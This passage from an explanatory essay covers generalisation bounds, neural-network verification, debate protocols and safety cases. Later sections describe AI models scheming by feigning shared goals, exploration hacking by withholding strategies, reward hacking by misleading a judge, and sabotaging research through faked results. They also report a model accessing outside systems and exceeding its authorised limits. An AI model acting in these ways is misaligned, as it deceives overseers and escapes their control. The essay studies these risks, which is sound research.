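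The number of weights doesn't appear in this calculation, but it affects how far the noise moves the parameters. In a network with a million weights, noise of 0.1 per weight moves them a distance of about 100, ten times as far as training did, and the network has to keep working after that. If it works only with noise up to σ = 0.02, the divergence rises to 125,000 and the square root to 1.02, which makes the bound vacuous, meaning it excludes nothing.

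In 2017 Dziugaite and Roy obtained a non-vacuous bound for a small network on MNIST by choosing Q to minimise the bound. Their result, like many later ones, applies to a network with random noise in its weights rather than the network that ordinary training returns, as *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) points out.

### Bounds for language models

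Compression can also keep the divergence small. If the prior treats all strings of b bits as equally likely, a model stored in b bits has a divergence of b·ln 2. A model with seven billion 16-bit weights would need about 155 billion independent examples to bring the square root down to ½, or about 19 billion if each weight were stored in 2 bits.

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* reports that Lotfi and co-workers used this kind of compression, together with fine-tuning and other techniques, to get non-vacuous bounds for large language models, including LLaMA2. But the bound for LLaMA2 covers a version with 2-bit weights, and it doesn't necessarily hold for the original model, which can behave differently.

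*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) shows how loose a non-vacuous bound can be. It measures loss in bits, and its baseline is a uniform guess among all tokens (words or word fragments) in the vocabulary. The calibration size is the amount of data used to compute the bound.

| Model | Calibration size | Measured loss | Bound | Uniform guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
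| Gemma-2B | 200,000 | 6.43 | 13.60 | 17.97 |
| Gemma-2B | 32,000 | 6.44 | 15.42 | 17.97 |
| GPT-2 Small | 200,000 | 7.37 | 14.84 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2 Small | 32,000 | 7.37 | 20.11 | 15.62 |

A loss of 6.43 bits equals guessing among about 86 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 13.60 bits equals guessing among about 12,400. So the best bound in the table proves that Gemma-2B does better than uniform guessing, but is far from the model's measured performance. For GPT-2 Small, the smaller calibration set gives a bound worse than uniform guessing.

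Bounds are easier to obtain when people adjust something smaller than the weights. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) gives non-vacuous bounds for choosing a prompt, the text that instructs a fixed language model. These bounds depend heavily on the prior. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a uniform prior over 20-token prompts gives each prompt a negative log probability of 216. With 200 examples and δ = 0.01, the square root in the bound is then 0.75. A prior that favours plausible sentences might reduce the negative log probability of a sensible prompt to 40, which lowers the square root to 0.35. The guarantee applies to the choice of prompt on one task and does not cover the model's own training. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) addresses training in which a model earns rewards for answers that a program can check.

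### Why no bound is tight everywhere

Better mathematics will tighten some of these bounds, but only so far. A generalisation bound is uniformly tight if it is close to the true loss for all algorithms and all data sources. Jiang and co-workers examined more than a dozen bounds in 2020 and found that none was uniformly tight. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) proves that no bound can be uniformly tight when the model has many more parameters than the data determine.

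For the linear predictor with the fitting set β₁ + 2β₂ = 2, gradient descent from zero returns (0.4, 0.8). This is perfect if those are the true weights but far off if the true weights are (2, 0). The training data and the trained model are the same in both cases, so a bound calculated from them is the same too. It has to be large to be valid in the second case, which makes it far too large in the first.

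Including the algorithm in the calculation doesn't remove the ambiguity, since gradient descent from zero ends at (0.4, 0.8) either way. The paper proves that if an algorithm achieves good accuracy on certain sources, no bound that depends on the algorithm can be uniformly tight for it. An algorithm that ignores its data and always returns the same model learns nothing, but it does have a tight bound, because the training examples are then a fair test of that model.

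The paper allows for other interpretations of these results. The results do not rule out bounds that are tight on a limited family of data sources, as in the work on linear regression with normally distributed inputs. Anyone who relies on such a bound for photographs or text has to justify assuming that the real data belong to that family.

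## Can checking the trained network replace a guarantee about training?

An engineer who can't prove that training ends in the good set can still train a network and test it. With a perfect test for membership of the good set, the engineer could train repeatedly with different seeds and keep the first network that passes. If each run independently produces a good network with probability p, the chance that at least one of k runs does so is

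1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each run succeeds independently with probability p = 0.2, at least one of ten runs succeeds with probability 0.89. With p = 0.01, that probability falls to 0.10, and raising it to 0.95 takes about 300 runs. A perfect test would therefore let us make up for unreliable training with more runs, unless p is practically zero, as it is for SGD on a parity of 100 bits.

### What a pass means when the test is imperfect

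Suppose the test accepts every good network but also 5 per cent of the bad ones. In 1,000 runs with p = 0.2, about 200 networks are good and pass, and about 40 of the 800 bad ones pass too. A network that passes is then good with probability 200/240, or 0.83. With p = 0.01, about ten good networks pass along with about 50 bad ones, and the probability drops to 0.17. The general formula is

p/(p + 0.05(1 − p)).

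More training runs make it more likely that some network passes the test, but they don't make a network that passes more likely to be good. Even with the test, it matters how often training produces good networks. For 99 per cent confidence in a network that passes, the test may accept at most about one in 400 bad networks if the chance p that a run produces a good network is 0.2, and one in 10,000 if p is 0.01.

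The engineer can't easily infer p from the pass rate either. If p = 0.01, about 6 per cent of networks pass. The same share would pass if training never produced a good network and the test accepted 6 per cent of bad ones instead of 5.

### Testing on held-out inputs

The usual test runs the network on inputs that played no part in training and, unlike stability bounds, needs no theory of training. If 3,000 independent trials produce no failures, the finite-class formula for a single hypothesis gives 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent.

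The 95 per cent in the example above is the chance that the test rejects a network that fails on 0.1 per cent of inputs, not the chance that a network that passes is free of this fault. Such a network still passes one time in twenty. If 99 training runs in 100 produce such networks, most of the networks that pass will have the fault.

Ruling out rare failures takes many tests, because n independent tests without a failure only bound the failure rate at about 3/n. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that engineers had tested in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if those trials were independent and none failed, they would only put the failure rate below about two in a million, and only for encounters like the simulated ones. Katz and colleagues point out that such testing can't prove that a neural-network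 version has no faults.

If every kind of input is at most ten times as common in use as in the test, the failure rate is at most ten times as high, so a bound of 0.1 per cent becomes 1 per cent. No such factor exists if some inputs in use never occur in the test. The ResNets that D'Amour and colleagues studied, for instance, did far worse on pixelated photographs than on ordinary ones.

A network's behaviour can also depend on parts of the input that differ between tests and real use, such as a question's format or a date. If one such part, t, is 1 in every test and 0 in real use, then testing cannot rule out any behaviour when t is 0, however many tests are run.

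Reusing the test inputs also weakens the bound. If 100 networks each fail on 0.1 per cent of inputs, about five of them will pass all 3,000 trials on average. To account for this, the finite-class formula with 100 hypotheses raises the required number of trials to about 7,600. The formula still holds if the engineer changes the settings after every failure, as long as the engineer learns only that the network failed and stops at the first pass. It no longer holds if the engineer studies the failed inputs and adjusts training to fix them, because the test inputs have then become training data.

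### Proving a property for every input in a region

Formal verification replaces sampling with proof. The engineer specifies a region of inputs and a set of unsafe outputs, and a program called a verifier tries to prove that no input in the region leads to an unsafe output. A sound verifier never proves anything false, so the 5 per cent in the formula above becomes zero, and every network that passes has the property, however small p is.

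Katz and colleagues represent each ReLU unit by two variables, z for the total it receives and a for the value it passes on, with a = relu(z). All the other relations in the network are linear. Take a network with one input x, two hidden units and the output y = relu(x) + relu(−x), which equals |x|. To prove that y is at most 1 whenever x lies between −1 and 1, the verifier looks for a counterexample that satisfies

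z₁ = x, z₂ = −x, a₁ = relu(z₁), a₂ = relu(z₂), y = a₁ + a₂, −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 and y > 1.

Each unit is either on, with z ≥ 0 and a = z, or off, with z ≤ 0 and a = 0. Once we fix these states, only linear equations and inequalities remain, which standard methods solve quickly. If only the first unit is on, y = x, which can't exceed 1. If only the second is on, y = −x, which also can't exceed 1. If both are on or both are off, x and y are zero. None of the four cases contains a counterexample, so the property holds.

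With 300 units there are up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues' algorithm, Reluplex, avoids most of them. It temporarily allows inconsistent values of a and z, corrects them step by step, and splits a unit into its two cases only after several corrections. Often it split only about 10 per cent of the units before the bounds it derived left one possible state for each of the others.

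No method is likely to be fast in every case, because Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. Their proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle asks for a choice of true or false for each variable that makes every clause in a list true, where a typical clause is "A or B or not C". Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false, so that "not C" is 1 − C. If the three terms of a clause add up to s, the network computes 1 − relu(1 − s), which is 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if none is. The network then adds up the results for all n clauses, and the total is n only if every clause is true. So finding an input with output n solves the puzzle. (To rule out inputs between 0 and 1, we can require x − relu(2x − 1) to be zero for each input x.)

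In the worst case, checking a network can be about as hard as the training problem that Blum and Rivest studied. Running the network once is enough to confirm a counterexample, but a proof that none exists may be extremely long.

### Bounds and branching

Most leading verifiers work with bounds. In the example, relu(x) and relu(−x) each lie between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2. This bound is correct but too weak, because the two units can't both reach 1 for the same x. Branching on the sign of x solves the problem. The second unit is off if x ≥ 0 and the first is off if x ≤ 0, so y is at most 1 in either case.

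Another remedy is to bound each unit by a straight line instead of a number. Between −1 and 1, relu(x) is never above (1 + x)/2 and relu(−x) is never above (1 − x)/2. The two lines add up to 1, which proves the property without branching. Some verifiers use zonotopes for a similar purpose. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) defines a zonotope as the set of points reachable from a centre by moving a limited amount along each of several fixed directions. Because x and −x both depend on the same direction, a zonotope preserves the fact that they add up to zero.

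In larger networks, these bounds are usually somewhat loose. The verifier carries them through all the layers, and if the final bound is too weak, it splits a unit or the input region and tries again on each part.

### What current verifiers can prove

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how thirteen verifiers performed on networks with between about 100 and 138 million parameters. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branching. It decided 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The table shows its results on some of the problem sets.

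| Networks | Parameters | Proofs | Counterexamples | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor controller | 275 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Binary traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGGNet-16 | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

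Progress on ACAS Xu has been fast. In 2017, Reluplex took about 110 hours to prove one property for 41 networks, and it timed out on four others. In 2026, three verifiers decided all 186 ACAS Xu problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

Parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The small vision transformers were harder for α,β-CROWN to verify than VGGNet-16, an image classifier about 2,000 times larger, probably because transformers contain more kinds of nonlinear steps. The input regions being checked can also be tiny. The vision-transformer problems let each pixel value change by 1/255, which is one brightness level, and another set lets a camera move by about a hundredth of a millimetre.

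How an engineer trains a network affects what a verifier can prove about it. Ladner and colleagues describe CIFAR10 classifiers produced by certified training, which favours networks that are easy to verify. One classified 84 per cent of test images correctly, and for 66 per cent of all test images the verifier α,β-CROWN also proved that no change of up to 2/255 per pixel value would alter the answer. For a similar network and changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57 and 35 per cent.

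Even two networks that compute the same function can differ in how hard they are to verify. Relusplitter, a tool that supplied some of the competition's problems, rewrites a network so that its outputs stay the same but proofs about them become harder. When training is repeated, p is therefore the chance that a run produces a network with the property and that the verifier can prove it.

Verifiers have bugs too. Eight of the thirteen gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. One of them, α,β-CROWN, made its single error on a set with deliberately hidden counterexamples. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, although real networks round their numbers. The organisers want verifiers to eventually produce proofs that a separate program could check.

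Current methods are still far from verifying language models. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that a verifier that can only query a model may have to try every input, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷ inputs of length ten. Verifiers that use the weights can do better, but for large networks they are usually incomplete, according to *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), meaning that they may fail to prove a true property. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies properties of attention in the first two layers of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, which is still far from proving something about the text the model writes.

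### Properties that nobody can state formally

Faster verifiers wouldn't help with properties that nobody can write as a formula. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) remarks that if we could formalise correctness, we probably wouldn't need a neural network. This is convincing for complete correctness, since an exact formula for "this photograph shows a cat" would itself be a cat detector, but less so for partial requirements. Katz and colleagues could state that ACAS Xu must never report "clear of conflict" in certain situations with another aircraft directly ahead, without specifying the best advice for every encounter.

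Even a simple formula can fail to express what people want. Another ACAS Xu property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-rated advice when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex found counterexamples in 35 networks. People later decided that this behaviour was acceptable, because the networks are meant to favour repeating their previous advice.

The competition's sentence classifiers show a different gap. One task is to recognise when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. The engineers turned rephrasings of a sentence into lists of 30 numbers, drew the smallest box around them, and asked for a proof that the classifier is right everywhere in the box. Such a proof covers infinitely many points, but a new rephrasing of the same question may lie outside the box.

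Results about broad notions such as safety depend heavily on the chosen definition. *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) defines a safe system as one that never makes a false claim, trust as the assumption that the system is safe, and artificial general intelligence as always matching or exceeding human capability. It proves that the three are incompatible. The definitions are very strict, since a single false claim makes a system unsafe.

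### The case for guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a position paper by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes basing AI safety on proofs of this kind. The approach has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which provides evidence that the system meets the specification in the world model.

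Such a proof would show that a particular system is good, however it was trained. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that AI in safety-critical roles should meet standards at least as strict as those for critical infrastructure. Above some level of risk or capability, they want developers to have to demonstrate safety. They think the approach could be feasible and produce competitive systems.

The quadrotor problems in the competition are a small-scale example. The world model is a small network that imitates the motion of a drone with four rotors, and the specification is a condition for stable flight within a given region. α,β-CROWN solved all 80 problems, but its proofs apply to a real drone only to the extent that the network imitates the drone's motion accurately.

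Critics doubt that anyone can build adequate world models for harder cases. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules it would be very difficult to get accurate enough data about the starting conditions. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar point about biology in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, saying that about 40 per cent of RNA is still unknown and that the proofs would also require quantum chemistry.

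Agustín Martínez Suñe replied to Dickson that the approach doesn't promise a failure rate of zero. A specification can include probabilities, so the goal may be to prove a limit on the probability of harm. This makes the proposal more realistic, but the limit still depends on the world model. If a proof limits the chance of harm to one in a million, but there is a 1 per cent chance that the world model omits something important, the overall limit is about 1 per cent.

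*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* continues the defense and singles out Dickson's post and Hatfield-Dodds's talk as the most substantive critiques. In the comments under that reply, a critic asked how anyone could construct a sound over-approximation of human psychology, a model that includes every reaction people might have. The interval bound on |x| shows the difficulty on a small scale. It was sound because it included every possible value, but it also included so many impossible ones that it proved too little.

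Runtime monitoring seems useful even with a guarantee, though a critic who called it an excellent idea also said that a real guarantee would make it pointless. A proof holds only while the world behaves as the model assumes, and a monitor can check whether it does. If the drone's measured motion departs from the imitated motion, for example, a simpler controller can take over.

Some advocates expect AI to do much of the missing work, and early evidence suggests that it can help build verifiers. Vibecheck, which its developers created with an AI coding tool over two months, came second in the 2026 competition, deciding only 56 fewer problems than the winner. However, the competition supplied the properties to check, so this result is not evidence that AI can write good specifications.

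The proposal is most plausible for software. A programming language has exact rules, and an engineer can specify that a sorting program must return the same items in sorted order. If an AI system writes such a program with a proof, a small proof checker can confirm that the program is correct, and nobody needs to know how the AI was trained. Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software, but he doesn't accept it as a substitute for work on AI safety. He also thinks developers who built only such tools would lose out to those who built generally capable AI.

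## What do safety arguments for AI systems assume about training?

Nobody can yet prove what a large language model will write, and tests may miss the situations that matter most. Some researchers therefore base their safety arguments on how developers train the model. If training rewards only honest answers, a model that earns nearly the highest possible reward should be honest. This argument needs a theorem about which behaviour the rewards favour and evidence that training gets close to the highest reward.

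### Debate as a training game

In 2018 Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a way to train models on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two models argue about an answer, a human decides who won, and reinforcement learning rewards the winner. The debaters break the question into smaller claims and pursue one at each step, so the judge has to settle only one narrow claim at the end. In a dispute about a long computer program, that claim might be which version of a library the program uses.

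A dishonest debater can exploit this process. Suppose x is the product of two huge primes, and a debater claims that x is prime. The debater divides the possible factors up to √x into 100 intervals and claims that each interval contains no factor. Both debaters can use a fast test to show that x isn't prime, so they know one of the 100 claims is false. But no known method finds the factor quickly, so the honest debater can't identify the false claim. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument.

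Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the two models different jobs:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives its probability that the true answer is yes.
2. The prover breaks the current claim into a few subclaims that together support it.
3. The estimator gives a probability for each subclaim.
4. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right.
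5. That subclaim becomes the current claim, and the process repeats until a human can judge the claim directly.

The prover gets a small reward at the start if its answer agrees with a random draw from the estimator's first probability. After that, it gains only by correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's errors. In the example with 100 intervals, the estimator can give every subclaim a probability of 99 per cent. If the prover says one of these estimates is too low, it gains 0.01 when the subclaim is true and loses 0.99 when it is false. The prover can't tell which subclaim is false, so on average it gains nothing.

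An honest prover can still win against a dishonest estimator, because an estimator that lies about the main claim must contradict either itself in a later round or the human at the end. The possible rewards grow each round, so catching the estimator late makes up for everything the prover lost earlier.

This works only if the argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, when each subclaim has a probability of at most some small e of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρ·e of being wrong. For example, if two thirds of all studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies find this is stable with ρ = 4. A proof with 100 necessary steps is much less stable. If exactly one step is wrong, and it is equally likely to be any of them, each step is 99 per cent reliable but the proof always fails, so ρ is 100.

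### What the theorem proves

Let d be the depth of the debate and v = 1/ρ^(d+1). Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if the prover knows the answers to all the subclaims and the argument is stable, it can guarantee an average payoff of at least v by being honest, whatever the estimator does. They also prove that for any prover that answers a fraction p of the questions correctly, some estimator holds its average payoff to at most p·v + η, where η is a small error that shrinks as the estimator gets more computing power. So a prover that faces a good estimator and still averages nearly v must answer nearly all the questions correctly.

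The second theorem expresses this as an equilibrium. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy and the other responds as well as it can. The leader chooses the strategy that gives it the most after that response. Here the prover leads. In every approximate equilibrium, the prover answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε, if three quantities are small enough:

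- η is ε·v;
- each player's payoff is within ε·v of the best it could get;
- the prover lacks the answers on at most a fraction ε·v of the questions, and its argument is unstable on at most the same fraction.

Roughly, the 5 comes from adding one ε for the estimator's error η, two for the two players' imperfect play, and two for the questions with missing answers or unstable arguments.

These conditions are demanding. With ρ = 4, d = 5 and ε = 0.01, v is 1/4,096 and ε·v is about 2.4 millionths. Training has to bring each player within about 2.4 millionths of its best payoff, in a game where a single reward can be almost as large as 1. The prover also has to know the answers to all but about two or three questions in a million. If these conditions hold, the theorem guarantees that the prover answers more than 95 per cent of questions correctly.

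The theorem proves that a good estimator exists and bounds its size relative to the prover's. The proof constructs this estimator by gradient descent, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that nobody can run the construction, because each step needs the true answers to the questions. The size bound is also large, at more than 10²¹ calls to the prover with ten subclaims per round and the numbers above. A much smaller estimator may be enough, but the theorem doesn't show how to train one.

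The proof's history is also a reason for caution. The first version defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, which made the main theorem wrong. Three of the authors found the mistake and corrected it.

### Why training may not reach the equilibrium

Gradient descent can fail to reach an equilibrium even in a tiny game. In one such game, one player chooses x to maximise x·y and the other chooses y to minimise it, with both numbers between −1 and 1. The equilibrium is at x = y = 0. If both players start near zero and take gradient steps at the same time with a learning rate of 0.1, each step multiplies their squared distance from the equilibrium by 1.01. After 100 steps, they are 64 per cent further away than at the start.

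The result changes if the second player finds its best response before each step the first player takes. The second player then chooses −1 when x is positive and 1 when x is negative, so the first player moves towards zero and ends up jumping back and forth within 0.1 of it. The first player needs smaller steps to get closer. Whether training reaches the equilibrium and how close it gets therefore depend on the training schedule and the learning rate, neither of which is part of the equilibrium's definition.

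Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume a training method that converges. They add that developers can tell whether training has succeeded from the prover's average payoff, which will fall below a known threshold if the prover can't make good arguments. But a high payoff is evidence of honesty only if the estimator plays well, because if training produced a weak estimator, the prover may be earning its payoff by fooling it.

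The two models must also have similar knowledge. In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's (2025) post about the protocol, *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Irving explains that a much stronger prover could make arguments that the estimator has no defence against. In the same discussion, Beth Barnes, who described obfuscated arguments in 2020, praises the theory but says that the protocol doesn't solve her original examples. The stability condition rules out any argument in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be right. If an honest prover has only an unstable argument, the protocol rejects it, which is safe but makes the protocol useless for that question.

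### A safety case based on debate

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by faking results. The agent works in an offline data centre, which the company resets after each task. The argument makes four claims:

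1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. In any such equilibrium, the agent makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays low during use, because debate training continues.
4. The agent can't do unacceptable harm with so few mistakes.

The theorem about prover-estimator debate supports the second claim. Supporting the first would require showing that a suitable pair of models exists, that training has settled, and that it settled close to the global equilibrium. A proof could establish that the models exist. As evidence that training has settled, Buhl and colleagues suggest checking that further training brings little improvement. This is weak evidence, because the networks that learned sparse parities often showed no improvement for a long time before they suddenly succeeded.

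The hardest step is to show that training has reached the global equilibrium and not just a local equilibrium, which is one where neither model can improve by making a small change. Buhl and colleagues note that efficient algorithms exist for Stackelberg games small enough to write out as a table, but a debate between language models is not such a game. They have no good evidence that SGD avoids getting stuck in a local minimum.

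The models might also deliberately avoid trying certain strategies so that training can't reinforce them, which is called exploration hacking. For example, a debater might never use a strong counterargument that it doesn't want people to know about. The reward would then stop rising even though better strategies exist. One proposed test is to freeze the prover and keep training the estimator against it. If the prover's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that it wasn't holding back. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to get a reliable guarantee against exploration hacking, and call this a major gap.

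The fourth claim makes some errors tolerable. Suppose the agent takes 2,000 actions per task and, on average, at most 1 per cent of them, or 20, are bad. If sabotage requires 200 bad actions, its probability is at most 20/200, or 10 per cent, even if the agent coordinates its mistakes. But this calculation depends on the error rate, which depends on the equilibrium. It also doesn't apply where a single bad action could be catastrophic. Buhl and colleagues conclude that their argument is not strong with current techniques.

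In its learning-theory agenda, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says that equilibrium guarantees hold only if training converges sufficiently, and it lists convergence as a research problem. AISI asks whether theory can detect when models are at a local minimum. It also asks for a critical learning rate for debate that would guarantee convergence to an equilibrium where honesty is the best strategy. More generally, it wants to know which starting scales, learning-rate schedules, data orders and architectures reliably lead to which kinds of solution.

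Even a successful debate might leave part of the problem unsolved. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael rejects some people's argument that truthfulness is enough for alignment because we could ask a truthful model what the right thing to do is. Buhl and colleagues leave open how far honest answers lead to good behaviour when a model acts on its own.

### What happens when people train debaters

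Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained provers and estimators on questions about long texts. They started with 1-billion-parameter language models and also tried ones with 3 and 8 billion. A stronger language model played the human judge. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 per cent in the smallest experiment, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. In a sample debate, the subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support.

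Guan and Hou conclude that gradient-based training may fail to learn an equilibrium that rewards honesty. That is true in principle, as the game with x·y shows, but their experiment is a weak test of it. The smallest prover was updated only every fifth iteration, or about 20 times in 100 iterations, and its outputs barely changed from the original model's. The results show that training had little effect in this setup, perhaps because the models were too small or the judge's feedback too noisy. They don't support the abstract's statement that the agents converged to strategies that exploit the estimator.

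A different debate setup has given better results. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained a large model on difficult mathematics questions, with a fixed language model as the judge. Without debate, the model learned to get high rewards by misleading the judge, which researchers call reward hacking. With debate, the judge stayed accurate for longer and the model's accuracy peaked higher. The paper reports that debate closed 45 per cent of the performance gap between a weak baseline and a stronger reference.

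The settings mattered a lot. A weaker judge led to faster hacking, but an extra round of debate made up for it. The debaters also had word limits of up to 150, and *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* suggests that without such restrictions, debate training would probably lead to hacking by default. This is evidence that developers can steer training by trial and error, but they would need to test the settings again before relying on them with a stronger model or a different kind of question.

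### The counting argument about AI goals

Equilibrium arguments are hopeful about training. A well-known argument reaches a pessimistic conclusion by counting the goals that a trained AI system could have:

1. Training tests a system's behaviour only in the situations that occur during training.
2. Many different goals would lead to the same good behaviour in those situations.
3. Only a few of these goals are the ones that the developers intended.
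4. Training has no strong tendency to choose the intended goals over the others.
5. So training will probably produce a system with some other goal.

The most worrying version concerns scheming, in which an AI system pretends to share its developers' goals while planning to gain power later. Almost any long-term goal could give a system a reason to scheme, because behaving well in training would help it survive and pursue the goal afterwards. A system that isn't scheming must have one of a narrower range of goals. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) describe this as a central reason the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith gives in a report for expecting scheming.

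The argument depends most on the fourth premise. Suppose 1,000 goals fit the training behaviour and ten of them are acceptable. If training is equally likely to produce each one, the chance of an acceptable goal is 1 per cent. If training is 1,000 times as likely to produce any given acceptable goal as any given bad one, the chance is 91 per cent, even though the number of acceptable goals is the same. *counting arguments in ai safety* limits its general form of the argument to cases where we have no strong reason to expect the rarer outcome.

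Belrose and Pope object that we can't conclude anything from counting unless we know the bias of the training procedure. The same reasoning, they point out, would predict that neural networks can't generalise. For example, there are about a million strings of 20 bits. After a network has seen the correct yes-or-no labels for 1,000 of them, more than a million labels remain open, and nearly all the functions that fit the known labels are wrong on about half of the rest. If training picked one of these functions at random, the network would learn nothing useful about new inputs. In practice, networks often generalise well.

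Evan Hubinger, who has argued that deceptive AI is a serious risk, replied that this comparison should count parameter settings or programs instead of functions, because simple functions correspond to many more of them than complex ones do. That count can explain why networks generalise, and Hubinger thinks it can still favour deception. The argument therefore resembles the volume hypothesis and has the same weakness: gradient descent doesn't choose parameters in proportion to their volume.

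Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" version of the argument, in which scheming is worth taking seriously until we know more because there are many ways to end up with a schemer. This version doesn't assume that every goal is equally likely. Critics answer that similar reasoning would have led us to expect overfitting. Defenders reply that people avoid overfitting partly because they spent decades finding methods that prevent it, and that nobody has a comparable record of preventing scheming. This is a fair reason not to take comfort from the success of ordinary training, but it doesn't give us a probability of scheming.

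The two sides agree that more needs to be known about the biases of training. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) reports that Hubinger and co-workers also consider these biases important for judging how likely deception is, because many kinds of behaviour outside training are consistent with the same training data.

### Goal misgeneralisation and the role of data

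Experiments have shown that a system can learn the wrong goal even when the reward is correct. Langosco and co-workers trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game, where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. It could still run and jump over obstacles, but it used these skills to pursue a different goal. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

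Getting the coin and going to the right earned the same reward in training, so the reward couldn't determine which goal the agent learned. Similarly, in the model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the data can't determine w₁ and w₂ separately if x₁ and x₂ are always equal in training. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of the training levels largely fixed the agent's problem, which suggests that a small amount of well-chosen data can change the outcome. But the experimenters knew which two goals to separate, and developers of a language model may not know which unintended goals also fit its training data.

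Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that the data can favour a wrong solution even if they are sufficient, in principle, to identify the right one. They use a result from singular learning theory, in which a solution counts as simple if its local learning coefficient λ is low. Suppose a complex solution does what the developers intended, while a simple one takes a shortcut. Let Δℓ be the extra loss per example of the simple solution, and Δλ the amount by which its coefficient is lower. After n examples, the Bayesian log-odds in favour of the simple solution are approximately

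Δλ·ln n − Δℓ·n.

When Δℓ is positive, the second term grows faster, so the intended solution eventually becomes more probable. If Δλ = 100 and Δℓ = 0.001, this takes about 1.4 million examples. If 2 per cent of the examples separate the two solutions and the shortcut's loss is 1 unit higher on each, Δℓ is 0.02 and it takes about 55,000. If the data never separate them, Δℓ is zero and the shortcut remains more probable however many examples there are. The result therefore depends on both the number of examples and the share of them that expose the shortcut.

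The formula describes Bayesian inference, which weights all parameters by how well they fit the data, rather than SGD, which follows a single path. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues treat the link between the two as a hypothesis with some supporting evidence. In an experiment by Carroll and colleagues, transformers learning linear regression first approached a simple solution and later moved to a more complex one, as the formula would suggest. In this case the simple solution generalised, while the complex one memorised the training tasks. A preference for simplicity can therefore help or harm, depending on which solution is simpler.

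In reinforcement learning, a shortcut can also keep a model from collecting the data that would correct it. For instance, an agent that always runs to the right will collect little data from the rest of the level.

### Safety decisions about training runs and finished models

In other industries, engineers develop a safety case throughout a system's life, starting at the design stage. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises researchers working on alignment safety cases for mostly treating the safety case as a justification for deploying a system that already exists. For an AI system, starting earlier would mean arguing that the training procedure is safe before a run begins, then updating the argument as the run produces evidence.

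Companies have begun to make safety decisions at both stages. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said it had paused its largest planned reinforcement-learning run (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, 2026). An unreleased model had accessed outside systems during an internal cybersecurity test, and OpenAI was tightening the limits on what its models could reach. The decision affected the training procedure, but it was mainly about containing a model while it trains. Better containment can prevent harm during a run without making the resulting model more likely to be safe.

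In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. The tests covered only this finished model, so they couldn't show how often the same training procedure, run with other seeds, would produce models with the same fault.
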